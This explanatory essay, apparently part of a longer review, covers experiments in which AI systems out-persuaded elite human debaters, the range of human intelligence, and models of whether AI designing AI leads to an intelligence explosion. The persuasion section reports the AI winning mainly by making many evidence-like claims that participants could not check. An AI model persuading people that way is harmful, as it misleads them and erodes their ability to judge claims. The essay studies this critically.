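Combining forecasts could provide an earlier test of whether forecasters have reached the limit of accuracy. If two forecasters are each wrong by ten percentage points, and their errors are independent, averaging their forecasts halves the avoidable part of the Brier score. So if an average of human and AI forecasts is reliably more accurate than either alone, neither the humans nor the AI had reached the limit.

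### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

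| Persuader | Preparation | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Most of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
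| AI systems | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 12.9 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, the AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 afterwards. No individual human persuader they assessed in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

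The AI had a large advantage in length and speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested AI systems limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length. These did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

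The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims that looked like evidence, which makes it closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to a mind that argues better.

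If headroom means what is possible with the same information and resources, the restricted AI showed none above the coached debaters. This supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but nobody knows how persuasive a fifty-word message could be. The result shows only that these AI systems found no better way to use fifty words, and the researchers had told them to rely on information, which may not be the best strategy for short messages.

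There is no practical reason to make an AI system write slowly. The fourth experiment gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

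Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

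The results show that trained people are not near the limit of persuasion by text, at least over a single conversation. They are weaker evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Someone who changes their mind about a policy or gives away part of an unexpected pound has not acted against their interests. The design also favoured the AI in some ways. Participants didn't know their persuaders, and human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A salesman might do better with a regular customer, and in a spoken conversation the AI couldn't deliver 294 words in a second.

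### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky argues that we exaggerate the differences in intelligence between people. He says a village idiot and Einstein should be almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, but we imagine all four evenly spaced. If he is right, a machine that takes decades to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

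AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* tested this against the history of AI and found that machines had usually taken decades to cross the human range. More recent tasks have gone faster:

| Task | Part of the human range that machines crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A rating of 1300 to world champion | About 40 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
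| Go | Most of the range | About 25 years |
| *Jeopardy!* (a television quiz) | Weaker champions to better than the best | 2 to 3 years |
| Persuasion by text | Average communicators to better than elite debaters | About 3 years |
| Forecasting | The public's median to roughly level with superforecasters | 1 to 2 years |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The quiz champions were already exceptional players, so AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range in *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least a decade. The persuasion estimate starts from a 2023 review that found AI systems about as persuasive as people on average, and not all of those systems were language models.

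Crossing times depend on how fast machines improve as well as on how much people differ in skill. A commenter on Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* points out that early chess programs worked mainly by examining every sequence of moves to a certain depth. Each extra move of depth multiplied the work, so exponential growth in computer speed produced only steady gains in depth. The forty years that chess took may therefore reflect this inefficient method as much as the distance between a weak player and a champion. Progress in forecasting and persuasion may have been quick because companies were spending enormous sums on general language models, which improved at both tasks along with many others.

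Direct measurements avoid this difficulty, and their results differ by task. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random members of the public, and AI was another 4.6 points ahead of the debaters. The human range was therefore narrower than the gap above it, much as in Yudkowsky's picture. In chess, AI Impacts puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and the world champion's at about 2800. The best programs are about 700 or 800 points higher, so the human range is more than twice as wide as the gap above it. A scale based on winning games also compresses differences near perfect play, but a beginner and a champion are still very far apart.

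Yudkowsky's strongest evidence is that all human brains are built in nearly the same way. AI Impacts replies that similar designs can still perform very differently. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, with the same basic body plan. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and some probably make brains work less well. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. On this view, we can learn little from the differences between people about how hard it would be to build something better than the best of them.

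On *Slate Star Codex*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander considers several ways to reconcile the two positions. One is that chess is an unnatural task that brains perform very inefficiently, so small differences in how people use their brains produce large differences in skill. He doubts that this is enough, because the same wide range seemed to appear in driving, which relies on abilities that brains evolved for, such as recognising objects and controlling movement. When he wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

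He finds the evidence most consistent with humans being much further above other animals than Yudkowsky's picture suggests. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that improved at a steady rate would then spend most of its time within the human range.

Alexander notes that this would be less reassuring than it sounds. Evolution took only a few million years to get from something like a chimpanzee to us, so if the distance is that large, intelligence must be fairly easy to increase once a certain design is in place. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger. A wide human range would give people more warning before machines overtook them, but also more reason to expect room above Einstein.

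## Whether an intelligence explosion would run out of room

Even if intelligence far above Einstein's is possible, machines may not be able to reach it by designing one another. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed every human. This assumes that each machine improves on the last by enough to keep the process going, and that better designs remain to be found.

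### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers sets out Good's argument as three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise makes an exception for what he calls defeaters, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't require a sudden leap.

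Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Even so, he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

The second premise requires engineers to build the first AI by a method they can easily extend to produce something more intelligent. Machine learning is such a method, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Having children doesn't qualify, and neither does copying a brain into software, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Companies now build their best systems with machine learning, so the second premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

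The third premise, which contains Good's intelligence explosion, relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for opponents to attack. Yet none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper for a special journal issue focused on it.

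How far intelligence could rise depends heavily on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, no generation will ever be more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, even though each improves on the last.

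Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can lead to large differences in what people design. He says that Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. But he is comparing two people who face the same problem, whereas each new generation of machines faces a harder problem than the last because it has to improve on a better design.

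He also considers the danger that small improvements lead to a dead end, where every minor change makes the design worse. Designers can sometimes escape by trying something completely different, as engineers did when they replaced propellers with jets. Evolution can't do this, because every intermediate form has to survive.

Like Good's argument, Chalmers's does not have to assume a single scale of intelligence. It needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If the link is weak, programming ability could explode while most other abilities improve little. Chalmers thinks a weak link would matter less than it seems, because a brilliant programmer that was bad at chemistry might still be able to write a program that was good at it.

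### Diminishing returns and the choice of scale

The proportionality thesis could fail badly. A post published by CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, argues that designing machines may have the same diminishing returns as chess, where multiplying a program's computing power adds only a roughly fixed amount to its strength. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows roughly like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post's author, who has studied computational complexity, finds such diminishing returns very plausible but admits that nobody knows whether machine design has them.

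Whether intelligence explodes also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers notes that if intelligence explodes on one scale, it will almost certainly fail to explode on another, such as the logarithm of the first. For example, a quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, but its base-2 logarithm rises by only one a year. So a claim that intelligence will or won't grow exponentially means little without a stated scale.

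The AI researcher François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles that companies now use to test AI, published the best-known objection to an intelligence explosion in 2017. Crivello quotes his main conclusions in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argued that civilisation is already a self-improving system, since scientists build tools that help later scientists, and that it advances at a roughly constant pace. He concluded that such systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, so in practice they "cannot achieve exponential progress".

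Chollet makes a similar case from the history of science in *The Singularity is not coming*. He says scientific progress is linear even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially and each generation uses the results of the last. He dismisses patent counts as evidence of exponential progress because they measure how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. That is fair, but a claim of linear progress needs a measure too, and scientific progress has no agreed unit.

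Crivello replies that civilisation has already gone exponential, and history offers some support for this. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. This is faster than exponential growth, so Chollet's "cannot" is too strong. But the acceleration ended in the 1960s, well before the Earth ran out of room for people. The feedback loop stopped because families chose to have fewer children, a factor its equation left out.

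Another reply is that civilisation is a poor model for machines that design machines. Scientists' tools have improved enormously but their brains have not, whereas in an intelligence explosion the researchers themselves would improve. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the improvement would outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky asks only whether Chollet's arguments are valid and does not try to make the whole case for an explosion. He points out that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Likewise, refuting Chollet's arguments does not settle whether an explosion will happen.

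The philosopher David Thorstad made a more detailed case against the explosion in 2024. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they warn that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption. One of his main objections is that ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

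The same figures can also support the conclusion that progress would speed up rather than slow down. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. If denser chips could do the research themselves, and twice the density meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated. Progress would slow only if ideas got harder to find faster than the number of researchers grew.

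This reply does not answer Thorstad's other main objection. Exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains in what computers achieve, as it did in chess. Chips can therefore improve explosively without intelligence doing the same.

### A model of AI research

Economists have a standard way to compare how fast researchers multiply with how fast ideas get harder to find. It comes from Charles Jones, who developed it in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to AI software, it reads:

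growth rate of software = k × (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of software)^β

The level of software here means its efficiency, or how much work a given amount of computing can do. The constant k sets the units. λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

The ratio r = λ ÷ β is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles, as long as effort is growing steadily. In the chip example, r is about five.

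Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles the research effort. If r is above 1, this extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty, and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, it comes later.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling takes about 89 per cent as long as the one before if r = 1.2, and about 135 per cent as long if r = 0.7.

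| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 19.7 months | 87 months | about 320 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little over three years with r = 1.2 and nearly 27 years with r = 0.7, so a modest difference in r determines whether software improves explosively or over decades.

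The slowdown at r = 0.7 depends on the number of chips staying fixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. If the world's AI computing power grew only that fast, software with r = 0.7 would settle into a steady improvement of about 2.6 times a year. They also report that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for a decade. If both trends continued, software would improve about twentyfold a year by the same formula. So r below 1 rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but still allows very fast progress while companies keep buying chips.

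### Adding a ceiling

The model sets no upper limit on how much software can improve, but real software must have one, since any task takes at least some computing. The simplest way to add a limit is to assume that improvement follows the model until the software reaches a ceiling, then stops.

| Room for improvement | Time to the ceiling, r = 0.7 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 25 months | 18 months | 16 months |
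| About 1,000 times | 27 years | 5 years | 38 months |
| About a million times | 550 years | 10 years | 50 months |

The value of r determines how quickly software reaches the ceiling, and the amount of room for improvement determines how good it is by then. With room for only an eightfold improvement, r hardly matters, because every version of the process ends in about two years, and any of them might disappoint someone who expected a superintelligence. With room for a millionfold improvement, r determines whether the process takes a few years or more than five centuries.

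A real ceiling would probably be less abrupt, with progress slowing as the remaining improvements became harder to find. Genewein and colleagues expect this kind of friction to turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. They say nobody knows where the levelling off would begin for AI research, because AI has only just started to automate that work.

An intelligence explosion can still happen if progress follows an S-shaped curve. Ord points out that if the curve levels off only after software has improved by many factors of ten, a model of explosive growth may correctly describe most of the improvement, even though the model applies for only a short time.

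### Growth to infinity

With r = 1.2 and no ceiling, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take 55 months. Chalmers describes an older version of this idea, by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, based on speed. In this version, computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, who are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years.

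Nobody thinks software will become infinitely efficient. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it, and regards the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. He also shows that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. If A is the level of software, the speed of improvement can rise with A in several ways:

| Speed of improvement | What happens |
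|---|---|
| Proportional to log A | Growth barely faster than a straight line |
| Proportional to √A | Growth with the square of time |
| Proportional to A | Exponential growth |
| Proportional to A × log A | Faster than any exponential, but finite at every date |
| Proportional to A to a power above 1 | Infinite at a finite date |

To find which equations lead to infinity, Ord adds up the time that each small step upwards takes. If the speed of improvement at level A is f(A), a small step takes 1 ÷ f(A) times its size, so the whole climb takes:

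t = ∫ (1 ÷ f(A)) dA, from the starting level to infinity

If this total is finite, software reaches infinity on a definite date. For A × log A, the total is infinite, so software accelerates forever without reaching infinity. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as A rises. Ord admits that few equations fall in this range and that growth could easily be pushed out of it if researchers duplicate work or ideas become harder to find.

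Ord's second, more practical point is that the equations assume every improvement helps the research immediately, whereas in reality somebody has to train a new system before it can help design the next one. He calls the time between one system and the next the generation time. Growth can't reach infinity on a definite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, because otherwise only a finite number of generations fit before that date.

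A fixed generation time, however, limits growth in practice only if there is also a limit to how much one generation can gain. Suppose that each generation takes three months, and that the first doubles the efficiency of software, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16, the fourth by 256 and the fifth by 65,536. After fifteen months, software is about two billion times as efficient. The increase is finite, but that would make little practical difference.

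### Estimating r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The rate of software improvement is reasonably well known. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year, and possibly sixfold.

Research effort is much harder to measure. A researcher might count employees, salaries, published papers or the computing used in experiments, but these have grown at different rates, and the companies keep most of the figures secret. With software improving threefold a year, r is 1.2 if research effort grew 2.5-fold a year and 0.7 if it grew 4.8-fold.

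The published estimates are therefore very uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. The ranges include values above and below 1, with much of the probability above it. Taken at face value, the estimates make a software explosion quite plausible, but according to the article, the data on both effort and results have serious problems.

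Two studies from Forethought, a research organisation, rely on evidence of this kind. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that once AI can do all the research, software might well improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They put the chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. These are informed guesses, and the range for r is wide enough to include both progress that soon fades and a very fast explosion.

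The past data also come from research done by people. If copies of one AI system all have the same ideas, both λ and r would be lower for machines than for people.

### Chips for experiments

Automated AI researchers would need computers to run experiments as well as to think, because AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have trained a system with it. If the supply of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers would have to share the same computing power for experiments.

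How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking and experiments start equally important, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000 while experiments stay the same. If neither can easily replace the other, so that total effort is their harmonic mean, total effort only doubles. If total effort is their geometric mean, it grows about 32-fold. If thinking can easily replace experiments, it might grow several hundredfold.

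Even the middle case would stop the explosion in the earlier example. With the geometric mean, doubling the amount of thinking raises effort by only about 41 per cent, which cuts r from 1.2 to 0.6. Ten doublings would then take about 210 months instead of 38.

People who expect an explosion reply that AI researchers could choose better experiments, run them on smaller systems and stop the hopeless ones early. Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, since a method that halves the computing needed to train a given system lets them train twice as many. On this view, the supply of experiments grows as the software improves, and r stays at 1.2.

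Sceptics answer that small experiments can mislead, because some methods that work on small systems fail on large ones. An experiment on the largest system a company can train uses all of the company's chips, so more efficient software doesn't increase the number of such experiments.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate whether more thinking could replace computing power. In one version of their analysis it easily could, but in another, which took into account that experiments must grow with the largest models, it hardly could at all. A company could test this more directly by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, which would be expensive but better than finding out during an intelligence explosion.

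### How much more efficient AI software could become

No one has proved how efficient AI software can be, so estimates start from the human brain. A brain uses roughly 10¹⁵ signals between neurons each second, or about 10²⁴ in thirty years, which may be long enough for a person to become a competent AI researcher. Suppose the first AI system able to do the same work takes 10²⁷ operations to train. Its training would then be about a thousand times less efficient than a human's education, leaving room for efficiency to double ten times before software learned as efficiently as a person.

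The human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible, so the real room could be much larger. Davidson and Houlden reasoned partly from a comparison of this sort. But the comparison could also exaggerate the room, for three reasons. Counting signals is a rough way to measure a brain's work. The thirty years leave out whatever evolution has built into a baby's brain. And the AI system learns far more facts than any person does, some of which may be necessary for its performance.

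Training efficiency also differs from the efficiency of running a trained system, which determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Genewein and colleagues report rapid improvements in both, but the two could have different ceilings. If systems came to need much less compute to train but no less to run, the number of AI researchers would stop growing, and the feedback in the simple model would largely disappear.

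### AI at work on AI in 2026

AI has helped with AI research for years. Ord's examples include a 2016 system that found better ways to train neural networks and a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in most AI. AI systems now also write code for their successors and run experiments to improve them. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI is plausibly already producing better training data for the next generation.

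The strongest sign of acceleration so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate doesn't show that feedback caused the change, because companies were also spending more on chips and staff. In the model with r = 1.2, feedback alone would need six doublings of software, or more than two years, to double the growth rate. A faster rise must have had other causes, such as more spending or AI taking over a larger share of the work.

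AI's share of the work also seems to be rising quickly. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. If research consisted entirely of such tasks, done one after another, and the agents instantly completed 46 per cent of them, research would be about 1.9 times as fast as without AI, up from 1.3 times at the March rate. The real gain is probably smaller, since people have to check the agents' work and deal with their failures.

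The same arithmetic shows why slow progress now would be weak evidence against an explosion later. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly, research would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it would be a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come at the end, when AI took over the last tasks from people.

Those tasks may be the hardest to automate. Ramez Naam's complaint that automated benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks applies fairly well to AI research, where scientists have to decide which experiments are worth running. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its researchers found none of the results useful. If AI can't learn this kind of judgement, the speed of research will still depend on people and will increase only by a limited factor. If AI does learn it, the evidence from 2026 will be of little use in predicting how fast research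 would go afterwards.

### Efficient software and what it can achieve

The standard model measures software efficiency, so it describes what Ord calls an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. A thousandfold improvement lets the same chips do a thousand times as much work of the same quality. In Bostrom's terms, this is speed or collective superintelligence. Ord notes that the model could understate what might happen, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he says an intelligence explosion proper still needs its own model.

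More AI labour would still change a great deal, even if AI became no better than it is now. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of running AI kept falling fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They describe a world where almost anyone could pay for runs like the ones that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

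Whether extra computing makes AI more capable depends on the task. Genewein and colleagues consider two extremes. If ability grows in proportion to effective computing, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of software, an efficiency explosion would also be an explosion in ability. If, much as in chess, each further step in ability needs several times as much computing as the last, the same explosion would bring only steady progress.

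So the room for improvement in software can be very different from the room for improvement in a task. Software might become a million times as efficient while daily weather forecasts reached only a few days further ahead. Or software might have room for only one more eightfold improvement, but that could be enough for a system to solve an important mathematical problem it had failed at before. A government that wants to know how much an intelligence explosion would change needs to estimate both.

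On the second, Sotala asks how much better than humans a machine could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions best serve its goals. It might become enormously better in mathematics, but it could not become any better at predicting the toss of a fair coin, however much it cost to run.
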